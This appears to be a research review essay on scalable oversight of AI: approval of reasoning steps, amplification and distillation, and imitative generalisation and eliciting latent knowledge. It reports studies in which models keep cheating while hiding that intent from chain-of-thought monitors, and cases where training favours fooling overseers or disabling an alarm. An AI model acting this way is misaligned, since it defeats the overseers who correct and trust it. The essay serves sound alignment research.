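A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so these results may exaggerate the problem for difficult work. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used hints that took several steps of reasoning to exploit. The models wrote out that reasoning where a monitor could see it. They could learn to avoid this, but only with substantial help. Step approval should therefore be more reliable on problems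 that a model can't solve without writing. There will be fewer of these problems as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

Approval can weaken the connection between the written steps and the answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing that it intended to. The training also rewarded the result, so the model scored best when it cheated and its chain of thought hid the cheating.

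MONA might avoid this if each part of the chain of thought counted as a separate step, because training would then not reward one step for helping the model cheat in a later one. Lindner suggested studying this in the training that developers use for real reasoning models. A convincing test would have to measure both whether the written steps looked better to the overseer and whether they still determined the answer.

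## Combining approved steps into work no single person could do

An overseer working alone can approve only the steps they understand. Christiano's main answer to Dai's question was to give the overseer help. If the overseer forbids a powerful technique, a large group of people and AI assistants might get the same result through many small steps that each look acceptable. The developer can then train a fast model on what the group produced. Researchers call the teamwork amplification and the training distillation.

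### One question, three calls

In *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano imagines a system that can't answer in one go whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds asks it three easier questions. It gives the answers that people measure solubility by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt, and that a litre dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. Using only these facts, the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

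Training repeats this process with harder and harder questions.

1. The overseer takes a question, asks copies of the current model simpler questions, and combines their answers.
2. The developer trains a new model to give the combined answer immediately.
3. The overseer swaps the old copies for new ones and starts again.

At first the model is untrained, so the overseer answers questions alone and the model learns to copy those answers. Suppose that from then on, the overseer answers each question by asking the latest model three simpler ones. The first model can do as much work as one person answering alone. The second learns from an overseer helped by three copies of the first, so it can do four times as much, and the next two can do 13 and 40 times as much. The tenth can do 29,524 times as much. If one person's part takes an hour, that is about fifteen years of full-time work. Yet each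 training example takes only one person and three calls to the latest model.

This calculation assumes that every model copies its teacher perfectly. In practice a model will make some mistakes, and the overseer may include them in the answers that train the next model.

### An hour's work in milliseconds

In the discussion under Dewey's post, Christiano argued that a person can spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI can then spend an hour on something harder and train its successor to do that in milliseconds. He hoped this would lead to AIs at the limits of technology that still reasoned in ways people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster. The division into steps would only have to be efficient enough to use during training, even if it were not competitive itself.

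Suppose a developer collects 10,000 training examples that take an hour of work each, or 36 million seconds. If people then use the model a billion times, the examples add only 0.036 seconds of work to each use. But the developer has to produce them before launch, while a rival can skip that work.

Oversight costs more when the overseer has to keep rating the model as it learns. Christiano allows the overseer and their assistants up to a day to improve on a model that answers in one second, so they can be 86,400 times slower. At that speed, if a second of their time costs the same as a second of the model's and ratings can make up only 10% of the total cost, they can rate about one answer in 780,000, and the model would have to learn a great deal from each rating.

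Christiano did not think a large overall slowdown was acceptable. In a 2018 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, he wrote that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed".

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano saw AlphaGo Zero as a working example of the idea. As in the unaligned benchmark, a network guides a search, here of 1,600 steps, and then learns to suggest the move the search chose. The search is the amplification, and the training is the distillation. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the network always has a better player to learn from.

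However, every game of Go ends with a winner, so the network's estimates of who will win are trained against actual results. Amplification has no such result to learn from and relies on the overseer's judgement about how to combine answers. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded in this sense and more likely to be stable.

Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that people often measure a Go program on a single scale, without separating its goals from its ability. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore good evidence that repeated amplification can make a system stronger, but little evidence that the system would keep its overseer's goals. Christiano did not expect a search like AlphaGo Zero's to stay aligned if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. He thought letting a well-meaning system think longer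 might make it both smarter and more aligned.

### Imitating the overseer or earning their approval

A developer can train the new model to imitate the answers the overseer and assistants would give, or to give answers they rate highly. Hubinger (2020) compares the two in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. With unlimited training, a perfect imitator would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Training on approval would lead to a tree that also contains models that try to win people's approval and might learn to fool them.

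Imitation therefore looks safer, but training on approval may produce a more capable system, because judging an idea is usually easier than coming up with it. Training on approval also rewards ideas that only sound good. Hubinger warns that a system trained this way can look more competitive than it is if it takes a long time to discover that an idea is bad.

Hubinger also distinguishes two conditions for being competitive. One is that a team with a reasonable lead could do the training without losing that lead. The other is that the finished system can do the jobs people want from advanced AI. He expected imitation to meet the first condition for work such as general decision-making but probably not for fine motor control. Even in decision-making, the finished system might fall short if the work depends on flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

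Imitation becomes harder as the loop continues, because the overseer's assistants keep improving while the model being trained may reach the limit of what it can learn. Christiano said this was the main reason for his argument on Arbital about the block-stacking robot. Suppose the overseer and assistants solve 95% of problems with proofs too difficult for the model to write, and reply "I don't know" to the rest. As with the robot, the model imitates them most closely by saying "I don't know" every time. A clumsier proof that the model could manage would count as a worse imitation, though the overseer would much prefer it.

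Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify their answers, as a teacher does for a child, and make them harder only as long as the model kept learning. Training on approval avoids the problem more directly, because the overseer can give a clumsy proof a good rating. But Dai worried that a model trained to earn high ratings would find flaws in the overseer's judgement. Christiano proposed keeping the model close to one that had learned by imitation, a restriction like the one in the Diplomacy programs. He also thought developers would have to fix the flaws anyway, because a competitive system needs to search many actions for the highest-rated one.

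Some researchers still defend imitation as the safe choice. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction and explain why they think each is mistaken. A critic of a plan that relied on this conclusion replied that pure imitation would lose too much capability, because a person keeps learning for months and years and a model trained only to imitate that person does not. A developer could let the system keep learning on its own, but the safety argument would then no longer apply.

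### Testing the loop on puzzles

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the whole loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model sees a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. For 53 moves, the overseer asks the model where the item will be after 26, asks for another 26 moves from there, and looks up the last move in the table. Once the model has mastered 26 moves, the overseer can therefore produce examples of 53 without having to keep splitting the problem until they have looked up every move.

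A hand-written program served as the overseer in place of a person. A second network learned to imitate the program and produced most of the training examples. This network needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the puzzle. A comparison model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

The models trained by amplification needed only somewhat more training to solve the puzzles than a model that learned from correct answers. They used about twice as much computing for each question, so roughly half of their computing was overhead. The experiment doesn't show whether that share would shrink in larger systems, as Christiano's standard requires. Developers also lack correct answers for the tasks amplification is meant for, so a real rival might have to rely on a flawed outcome reward.

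The researchers acknowledged that their experiments did not test whether people can divide real tasks in this way. They were more optimistic about the number of examples needed, since dividing a task with an assistant's help is easier than solving it alone.

The finished models did not have to follow the overseer's method. Christiano and colleagues considered this flexibility important, because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But it weakens the case for safety, because the fast model may reach the same answers as the slow process, whose steps the overseer approved, by reasoning that nobody has approved. Amplification is an attempt to deny the third of the five premises, that approved steps cannot match a forbidden technique, by partly giving up the first, that the system uses only approved reasoning.

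The developer could restrict distillation to methods that people trust, but that may bring back the loss in performance. A commenter under Christiano's post on AlphaGo Zero expected the same loop to produce a stronger AI if the developer ignored safety and distilled with the most capable methods available. The commenter gave a 5% chance that OpenAI could use the loop to build a safe general AI in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, 30% for at most ten times as long, and 60% for at most a hundred times, but knew of no strong evidence either way. Christiano had written in 2017 that there was perhaps as much as a 50% chance that his basic strategy could eventually train a harmless version of a leading kind of reinforcement learning agent. The two predictions concern different outcomes, and both are guesses.

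### Testing the idea on people

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied whether people could solve problems in small, separate pieces. Ought (2018) described seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In most sessions, the participants worked together on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Ought used the sessions to improve its methods and did not treat them as evidence for or against this way of solving problems.

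Ought (2020) reported a more formal experiment. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. They supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the argument and never the whole review, and at least four people judged every step. Ought accepted a claim only if all the steps supporting it passed.

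The main analysis covered 49 arguments, with 24 true claims and 25 false ones, and 2,722 judgements.

| What the judges could see | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Share of all claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| One step of an argument with smaller claims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

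The 100% comes from only two accepted claims. In the last row, Ought accepted ten true claims and one false one, which is a good record for safety, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. A rival that could read the whole review would presumably have accepted most of those 14.

The results are also fragile. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought chose the scoring rule for each row after seeing the data. Only 60% of accepted claims were true under a rule that passed a step if the 25th-percentile judgement was above 50%. The experiment did not establish that breaking the argument into smaller claims worked better than using quotations alone.

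The mistakes show why dividing a task can be hard. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. Other parts of the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear. In another review, the critic implied that a film was good by describing several scenes. The paragraph as a whole was positive, but no single sentence showed this clearly. Ought believed that larger trees of claims would help and that rebuttals should be able to include explanations, but had tested neither idea.

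Owain Evans, one of the researchers, posted the results on an online forum, where Dai later asked what had happened to the work and what that implied for such schemes. An experiment with a few dozen people could not settle the question, because Christiano's proposal relies on much larger trees than any group of volunteers could fill.

### Tests with language models

Language models can complete much larger trees of subtasks. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise passages, then to summarise the summaries until it had covered a whole book. People could oversee this long task because they could judge each summary without reading the book. However, only about 5% of the book summaries were as good as those written by people.

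Ought later used language models too. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues divided questions about research papers into separate model calls, found the calls that went wrong and improved them. Accuracy at describing the placebo in medical trials rose from 25% to 65%. People could inspect every intermediate answer, and understanding the process helped them improve its performance.

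Keeping the pieces separate can also lower accuracy. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer each part of a question without seeing the rest. Its written reasoning reflected more faithfully how it reached its answers, but its accuracy only sometimes came close to that of an ordinary chain of thought.

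Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took task division further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs. They asked a model for one move at a time, repeating each question until one answer led the others by a large enough margin. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

This kind of voting could help with the problem in Dewey's argument, where an overseer's occasional errors accumulate over a long chain. But it works well only if the errors are largely independent. If an overseer and all their assistants share a blind spot, they will vote for the same mistake. The researchers also told the model how to solve the puzzle, so the experiment shows that models can carry out a very long plan in small pieces, but not that they can come up with one.

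*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model decide how to divide the work. The model stores a long document outside its context, writes code to look through it, and gives parts of it to copies of itself. On a task that required comparing many pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored close to zero alone and 58% with this method. In a 2026 version of the paper, training a model with 8 billion parameters on records of a larger model dividing tasks raised the smaller model's average score by about 28%.

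This is good evidence that dividing tasks can add ability on long documents, where nobody needs to understand everything at once. But the trained model learned to divide tasks better, whereas Christiano proposed training a model to do them in one go. The model also chose its own divisions without needing an overseer's approval. None of these experiments ran the full loop for many rounds and compared the result with a model trained on outcome rewards.

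### Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, argued in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* that an early version of the scheme could compete only with rivals whose ability came from learning. It could copy skills that improve through feedback, such as recognising objects. But people also reason about questions on which they get little feedback, such as those in philosophy. Taylor compared the two kinds of ability to those of an investor, who looks for signs that a project will succeed, and an entrepreneur, who has to work out how to run it.

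Taylor thought that a rival AI could become powerful through search or logic, or in ways nobody could explain as learning. For example, it might closely copy the structure of a human brain or evolve in a large simulated world. Christiano's method would then have no equivalent.

Christiano agreed that AI progress had other sources, but replied that learning was the main one, posed much harder safety problems than the others under discussion, and was easier to study. When he tried to analyse alternatives such as evolution, learning seemed to be the hard part of those too.

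Learning has remained central to the strongest systems, which mostly supports Christiano's choice of priority. The 2018 puzzles suggest that a model can learn some kinds of search through amplification, since one puzzle was to find the distance between two points in a network. But the overseer program already contained a method for dividing that search. Taylor's objection still applies when a rival discovers a method of search or reasoning that the overseer doesn't know how to divide.

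### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky doubted that a system would be aligned just because its parts were. He imagined good people carrying out the individual operations of a computer without knowing what it was computing. Their good intentions would not prevent them from running a harmful program. Workers who each see one small part of a task could be in the same position.

Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He argued that a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak assistants that did not do this, combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing such optimisation, and repeat the process. He accepted that the method would have failed if the assistants ended up running a harmful search that none of them understood.

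Yudkowsky also doubted that small steps could add up to great ability. He asked how workers who each lived for one day and started out knowing only arithmetic could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. They might learn some algebra by evening, but none would live long enough to understand the calculus the method required.

Christiano had described a similar difficulty in *Capability amplification*. Suppose people who have never seen calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, and each has only one day to work on it. No single person has time to understand the theory, so the group would need to spread that understanding across many people and still explain the theory correctly. He wrote that this sounded hard. He used "obstruction" to mean any level of ability that amplification cannot get past, and he wanted researchers to look for obstructions and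 ways around them at the same time.

In reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each person had only a short time, and that experiments should settle the question. Today's language models make Yudkowsky's example less difficult because they have learned calculus and relativity from human text. The problem remains for ideas that no person or assistant has yet understood, and a rival free to experiment could gain the most from those ideas.

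In Yudkowsky's other example, a network plays better Go when it has longer to think, but only up to a point. If a developer keeps training it to predict what it would conclude after more thought, its answers will eventually stop changing, even if they are wrong. AlphaGo Zero avoids this because the result of each game provides an outside standard. Christiano's method has no such standard, so it has to rely on people's ability to notice and correct their own mistakes if they think for long enough.

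### Dai's question about dividing the work

Dai wanted to know how "a group of short-lived humans who don't know their own values" could divide any task safely and still perform as well as any competitor. An overseer might carry out every step correctly and still fail because they chose the wrong steps. Dai compared choosing the steps to programming, where a mistake in the instructions can ruin the result even if the computer follows them perfectly.

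Christiano hoped that a team could catch flaws that an individual would miss, including by testing each new model for dangerous behaviour before relying on it. A test that misses a problem 10% of the time could still be useful because the developer can repeat it, and three independent tests would all miss the problem only once in a thousand times. Dai pointed out that an overseer could be good at testing models on average and still fail on the model they were about to use. Christiano replied that about half of the overseer's training tasks should be tests of the current model, so repeated failures on it would lower the average. Training this way makes a persistent failure less likely, but it relies on the training eventually correcting whatever the tests miss.

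They also disagreed about how well anyone needs to understand the process. Dai thought that to trust an AI's reasoning, people should either know why it was correct or have good evidence that it would reach the same conclusions careful people would reach with plenty of time. Neither seemed likely if part of the system was a learned imitation of a person, which is hard to inspect. Christiano thought it would be enough for the AI to be competent and to help people stay in control while they worked out what they wanted. He pointed out that people use toasters and textbooks without a philosophical account of how the makers designed them. Dai replied that it is much easier to show that a toaster won't bias someone's reasoning.

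If each piece is large, an AI may manipulate an overseer with a long, unfamiliar argument, and the next model would then learn from the overseer's distorted judgement. Dai saw that smaller pieces reduce this danger but may leave out information the overseer needs. Ought's judges lacked such information even when nobody was trying to manipulate them. They could read a short quotation in seconds, but the fact that would have changed their minds was often elsewhere in the review.

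## Using knowledge that people cannot explain

An overseer has a harder problem than Ought's judges when an action keeps working but nobody can explain why, even with all the evidence in view.

### Rejecting what nobody understands

In a later exchange with Christiano, Dai asked why an overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose reason they don't understand. The agent would then be no better than its overseer, but amplification could raise the overseer's level later. Christiano replied that an action might work well in practice even though the reason is very hard to discover. He thought such regularities could be very important to how people act intelligently. By the time amplification has uncovered the reason for one such action, the agent will be able to find more sophisticated actions whose reasons amplification can't yet uncover.

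Medicine relies on many regularities that people cannot explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it works in 1971. Before then, doctors who refused to prescribe it because nobody could explain it would have done worse than doctors who prescribed it.

Dai then suggested that the overseer could approve an action because it has good results, without being able to explain them. Christiano objected that the agent might know a reason why the results only look good. For example, the owner of a computer network might give an AI a high reward whenever there is no sign of an attack. Training would then favour any action that leaves no sign of an attack, including disabling the alarm.

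Asking the AI to explain itself may not help. The overseer sometimes needs a hint about what is wrong with an action, and the AI's knowledge may come from complicated patterns in its training data that no hint could convey. Dai proposed letting the overseer see the training data too, but Christiano saw no guarantee that the overseer could use it as well as the AI does. Christiano also doubted that anyone could apply a rule against actions they don't understand, because every real action has some consequences that people understand and others that they don't.

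Christiano accepted that overseers also have to reason from past success, and that a system that never did so would not be competitive. Dai pointed out that people who defend a network by trial and error can fool their own alarm in the same way. But training is much more likely to find a defence that fools the alarm, because it may try millions of defences while a person tries only a few.

### How much a good record proves

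Even a perfect record may be little evidence about cases that nobody can check. An overseer might give a 60% probability to the theory that a method is always right, and 40% to the theory that it is right only when people can check it. Under both theories the method passes every check, so after a thousand successes the probabilities are still 60% and 40%.

Dai worried that the second theory could keep a probability of almost 50%, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on many such judgements. If a scheme depends on ten independent methods, each with a 60% chance of being right in the cases nobody can check, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6%.

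Christiano asked where the 50% came from. The theory that a method works everywhere is usually simpler than the theory that it fails exactly in the cases nobody checks, so it should start with a higher probability. If the second theory starts at one in a thousand, the probability that all ten methods are right is about 99%. He added that errors in unchecked cases would probably not be catastrophic unless the method was giving true answers to earn trust that it would later exploit. A record of success can't rule that out, so the overseer needs to know something about how the method works internally.

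### Ramanujan's intuition

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, often in flashes of insight that he could not explain. Someone once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task was to find n and the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, and anyone can check it, because both sides add up to 20,706. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solves every puzzle of this kind. When asked how he did it, he said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction.

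In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu used Ramanujan to challenge Christiano's approach. HCH is the imaginary tree of people consulting one another. Zhu agreed that explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's results, nearly all of which mathematicians have since proved. But he saw no reason why explicit steps should reproduce the intuitions that led Ramanujan to those results. If an AI proved theorems in Ramanujan's way, the people in the tree might be able to confirm its discoveries but not to make them.

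Dai guessed that the tree would have to work out how the AI reasons and then copy it. This could require a new theory, for example of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the computation required might grow much faster than the computation needed to run the AI. If understanding a computation of n steps takes 10n steps, the tree is always ten times slower. If it takes n² steps, understanding a computation of a million steps takes a trillion. Another participant suggested that the tree could treat any computation it can't understand within a fixed number of steps as problematic. This would limit how long checking takes, but the tree would again reject methods that work.

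### Words and the thoughts beneath them

Yudkowsky made a broader version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that "words only trace our real thoughts", and that no dataset can contain the parts of thought beneath them. He concluded that training a powerful system entirely on human words is hard and probably impossible, unless the system contains inner intelligences that work out how people think. Such a system, he argued, would no longer really be thinking by imitation. He also expected an AI's concepts to be too alien to translate well into human ones.

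Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this was fairly plausible but not obvious. He pointed out that many techniques lie between copying individual steps of reasoning and training only on outcomes. He also thought that imitating human thought had something like a 50% chance of being economically competitive, and that progress in language models had raised that chance. An AI might learn much of how to think by predicting people's words, even if the words are a shallow record of their thoughts, because it gets feedback on every prediction.

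Developers have since combined the two approaches. One commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* noted that current language models clearly no longer only imitate people. This fits Yudkowsky's claim but doesn't prove it, since developers would add outcome rewards even if imitation alone were only slightly worse. Christiano's point about intermediate techniques has held up better than his estimate for imitation.

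The reviewer, who is not an alignment researcher, disputed another of Yudkowsky's claims, that if people can fully understand an AI's actions in a field, the AI must be weaker than they are in that field. As of April 2026, AI models were much better than the reviewer at security research, but the reviewer thought almost nothing they could do would be hard to follow if it were economical to have them narrate their work. A commenter replied that an advanced design might take people months or years to understand. Both could be right, in which case an overseer could eventually understand nearly everything but have fallen behind by the time they did.

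### Knowing whatever the system knows

Christiano's most ambitious response was to require the overseer to be better informed than the system they oversee. He called this universality and proposed a definition in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). The definition counts the overseer's answers to questions as their beliefs, and whatever would reasonably explain a program's behaviour as the program's beliefs. For example, a chess program's moves might imply a belief about how much a pawn is worth.

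Let E₁ be the overseer's expectations, E₂ the program's, and E those of a developer who is deciding whether to trust the overseer. The overseer's beliefs dominate the program's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

Dominance means that whatever the developer learns about the two sets of beliefs, they still expect the overseer's estimate to be right on average. Suppose the overseer gives a plan a 60% chance of success, and the program's behaviour implies 95%. If learning both figures would move the developer to 80%, the program has useful information that the overseer lacks. If the developer would stay at 60%, dominance holds in this case.

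A universal overseer dominates every program while using only slightly more resources than the program does. In the discussion, Christiano said he was aiming for an overseer that used a constant multiple of the program's resources. A universal overseer would solve the problem of the disabled alarm. If a program proposed a computer design with a hidden backdoor that an attacker could use, the overseer would know about the backdoor and could refuse the design.

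An overseer who ignores methods they don't understand can't meet this standard. Suppose a program searches for a rule that labels photographs correctly, then applies the rule to a new photograph. The rule's good record is a reason to believe what it implies about the new photograph, so a universal overseer has to take that into account. Christiano considered how an overseer might do this for three kinds of program.

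- **A program that reasons from axioms.** The overseer can follow the deductions and see that they predict the data well. That is evidence for the axioms, and the overseer can then reach the same conclusions.
- **A program that simulates physics.** The overseer can test the simulation in the same way, but may also have to translate it. If the program simulates a room atom by atom, they need to work out which atoms make up Alice and what the simulation implies about her.
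- **A program that uses an alien method.** Christiano imagined one that forecasts the stock market by finding the matrix with the largest determinant that satisfies a long list of constraints. An argument for why this works may be harder to find than the method itself, and much longer. Other good methods may have no such argument at all.

In the third case, Christiano hoped the overseer could learn what the matrix's entries mean by looking for the simplest explanation of why the matrix works. He called this discussion pretty speculative and said that methods that "just work" worried him most. He also thought none of the practical systems he listed was likely to be universal without further ideas.

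Dai argued that an overseer who understood everything a model was doing would in effect be programming it by hand, one small adjustment at a time, and that such a slow method could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano answered that the overseer only needs to know the facts the model has learned, which is easier than understanding everything it does. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet using it is much easier than choosing the line by hand. This is a good answer for simple models, but it doesn't show that an overseer could keep up with a model that has learned billions of regularities.

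### Putting the knowledge into words

In 2020 Christiano proposed "learning the prior", now also known as imitative generalisation, a method that tries to extract regularities in data in a form people can read. When a neural network is trained on past cases, many rules may fit the data equally well. Which rule it learns depends on its prior, meaning how likely it considers each rule before seeing the data. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thought that networks use the "wrong universal prior". People are better at judging which rules are plausible, but they can't read a billion examples.

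Christiano's method gives the reading to a computer and leaves the judgement to people. Let z be a set of written claims about the world, x a past case, and y its known answer. The computer looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the past cases.

1. People judge how plausible z is in itself, which gives P(z).
2. They take z as true and predict the answer to one case at a time, which gives P(y | x, z).
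3. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgement, so that the computer can test many versions of z.
4. People use the best z to answer a random sample of the new cases. A fast model learns to imitate these answers and handles the rest.

The fast model only has to deal with cases like those it was trained on. People, guided by z, use their judgement for the harder task of applying past lessons to new situations.

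### An example with moles

Suppose a developer wants to use an archive of mole photographs, each labelled as cancerous or harmless, to judge photographs that people take with their phones. In the archive, dermatologists usually laid a ruler beside any mole that worried them. The search finds three candidates for z.

- **Border:** moles with irregular borders are usually cancerous. People give this a prior probability of 1 in 100, and predictions based on it give the correct label a probability of 90%.
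- **Ruler:** moles with a ruler beside them are usually cancerous, whoever took the photograph. The prior is 1 in a million, but the correct label gets 98%.
- **Both:** irregular borders are a sign of cancer, and the dermatologists used rulers for moles they already suspected. The prior is 1 in 10,000, and the correct label again gets 98%.

The table gives each candidate's total score, using natural logarithms. The highest score wins.

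| Candidate | Log of the prior | Score after 20 photographs | Score after 200 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border | −4.6 | −6.7 | −25.7 |
| Ruler | −13.8 | −14.2 | −17.9 |
| Both | −9.2 | −9.6 | −13.3 |

Border ranks first after 20 photographs because it is the most plausible. After 200, Both ranks first because it fits the data better. Ruler fits exactly as well as Both, but people find it a hundred times less plausible, so it always ranks below Both. An ordinary network trained on the archive might learn either Ruler or Both. The difference matters for the phone photographs, which have no rulers, because someone who believed Ruler would call every mole harmless, while someone who believed Both would look at the borders.

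The result depends on the search finding Both. If it doesn't, Ruler overtakes Border after 108 photographs, and more data then makes the misleading claim look even better.

### How the method could fail

The method may require too much computation. An unrestricted rival only has to learn to predict y from x. The approved system also has to learn how people would predict y given any z, and then search for the best z. Christiano thought this was a difficult engineering problem but was relatively optimistic about solving it.

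The predictions may also be worse than those of ordinary training, because even good notes can leave out what people learn from years of practice. A dermatologist who has seen 50,000 moles may recognise a cancer without being able to explain how. If z can't capture that skill, someone who relies on z will do worse than a network trained directly on the photographs. Christiano's standard requires the approved system to do at least as well as that network.

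A useful z might be far too long to read. Christiano suggested it could be a library, with another model producing any passage on request. Amplification or debate would help people use it. He later became less optimistic about this kind of compression. He came to think z would have to reflect the structure of the rival's neural network, and expected it to be about as large as the network's parameters.

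In one version of the method, z is a neural network with notes on what each part does. The notes can be wrong without making the predictions worse. If the part of the mole network that detects rulers had the note "border detector", the labels for the archive would be just as accurate. People would have to spot the error from the network's structure.

People are also poor at judging priors, especially for long lists of claims that affect one another. Amplification might help. People could also adopt the network's own prior if they decided it was better, but doing so would bring back the risk of rules like Ruler.

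Finally, the fast model could fail too rarely for anyone to notice during training. Suppose each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being disastrous. The model would have a 90% chance of answering 10,000 training questions without a disaster, and a 63% chance of at least one disaster in the next 100,000 questions. Christiano agreed that the method only ensures good average quality and that developers would need other safeguards against rare failures.

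### When the familiar concepts disappear

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, examined the method in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The report imagines an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what its cameras will show. ARC wanted to train a "reporter" that would use the AI's knowledge to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. Training the reporter was allowed to use only slightly more resources than training the unaligned benchmark, the unsafe design that Christiano wanted safe AI to match.

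One idea was to use AI assistants that do science and explain their findings to people. ARC objected that training a network may take fewer resources than gaining the same knowledge by doing science. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

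Imitative generalisation avoids this objection, at least in the best case, because it searches for the claims that give the best predictions. But those claims might not be stated in terms of diamonds or robbers. People could then predict what the cameras will show and still not know whether the diamond is safe. ARC compared this to receiving the computer code for a simulation of our universe. People might learn to recognise themselves in it within a few years, far sooner than they could have discovered the code. But ARC could not say how they would know they had matched it to reality correctly.

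ARC also considered training the reporter on questions that people can already answer, but an honest reporter and one that predicts what a person would say give the same answers to those questions. Penalising complexity favours the honest reporter at first, because the other one has to contain a model of how people think. But an honest translation may get more complicated as the AI's own model of the world grows. Penalising slow reporters looked more promising, and ARC left it as an open question.

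### What researchers tried next

ARC then looked for explanations that no person would have to read. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu studied arguments that assume things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. For example, if 10% of emails are long and 20% contain a link, the first estimate is that 2% are long and contain a link. ARC hoped that a computer could explain a network's normal behaviour in this way and raise an alarm when the network gave a similar answer for a different reason. This avoids the problem of an unreadable z, but the alarm only shows that something is unusual, so it could go off for a brilliant new idea as well as for a trick.

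In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested a related approach to estimate how often small models would produce outputs too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. Methods that analysed the models' internal calculations were more accurate than ordinary sampling, but choosing the samples carefully worked better than either.

Other researchers have had some success reading knowledge directly from a model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful performance, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. However, people could already answer these questions, so the models' knowledge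 did not involve concepts that people lack.

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2024) describes what may be the closest practical method to imitative generalisation. A language model reads labelled examples, writes general claims about them, and keeps the claims that predict best. On tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, these claims led to better predictions than showing the model a few examples. On two of the tasks, they also beat ordinary supervised training. This is encouraging evidence that readable knowledge can be competitive when there is little data, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks where an unrestricted AI can learn from billions of examples.

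### Learning from a stronger player

People can also learn an AI's concepts themselves, which can help them safely approve more of what it does. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn such concepts in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched AlphaZero's internal activity during chess for patterns that might correspond to unfamiliar ideas. They kept ideas that another network could learn from examples and that were not typical of human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions illustrating these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

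The grandmasters learned from moves without written explanations, so people may be able to absorb knowledge that nobody has put into words. Professional Go players seem to have done the same on a larger scale. Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). Play improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before.

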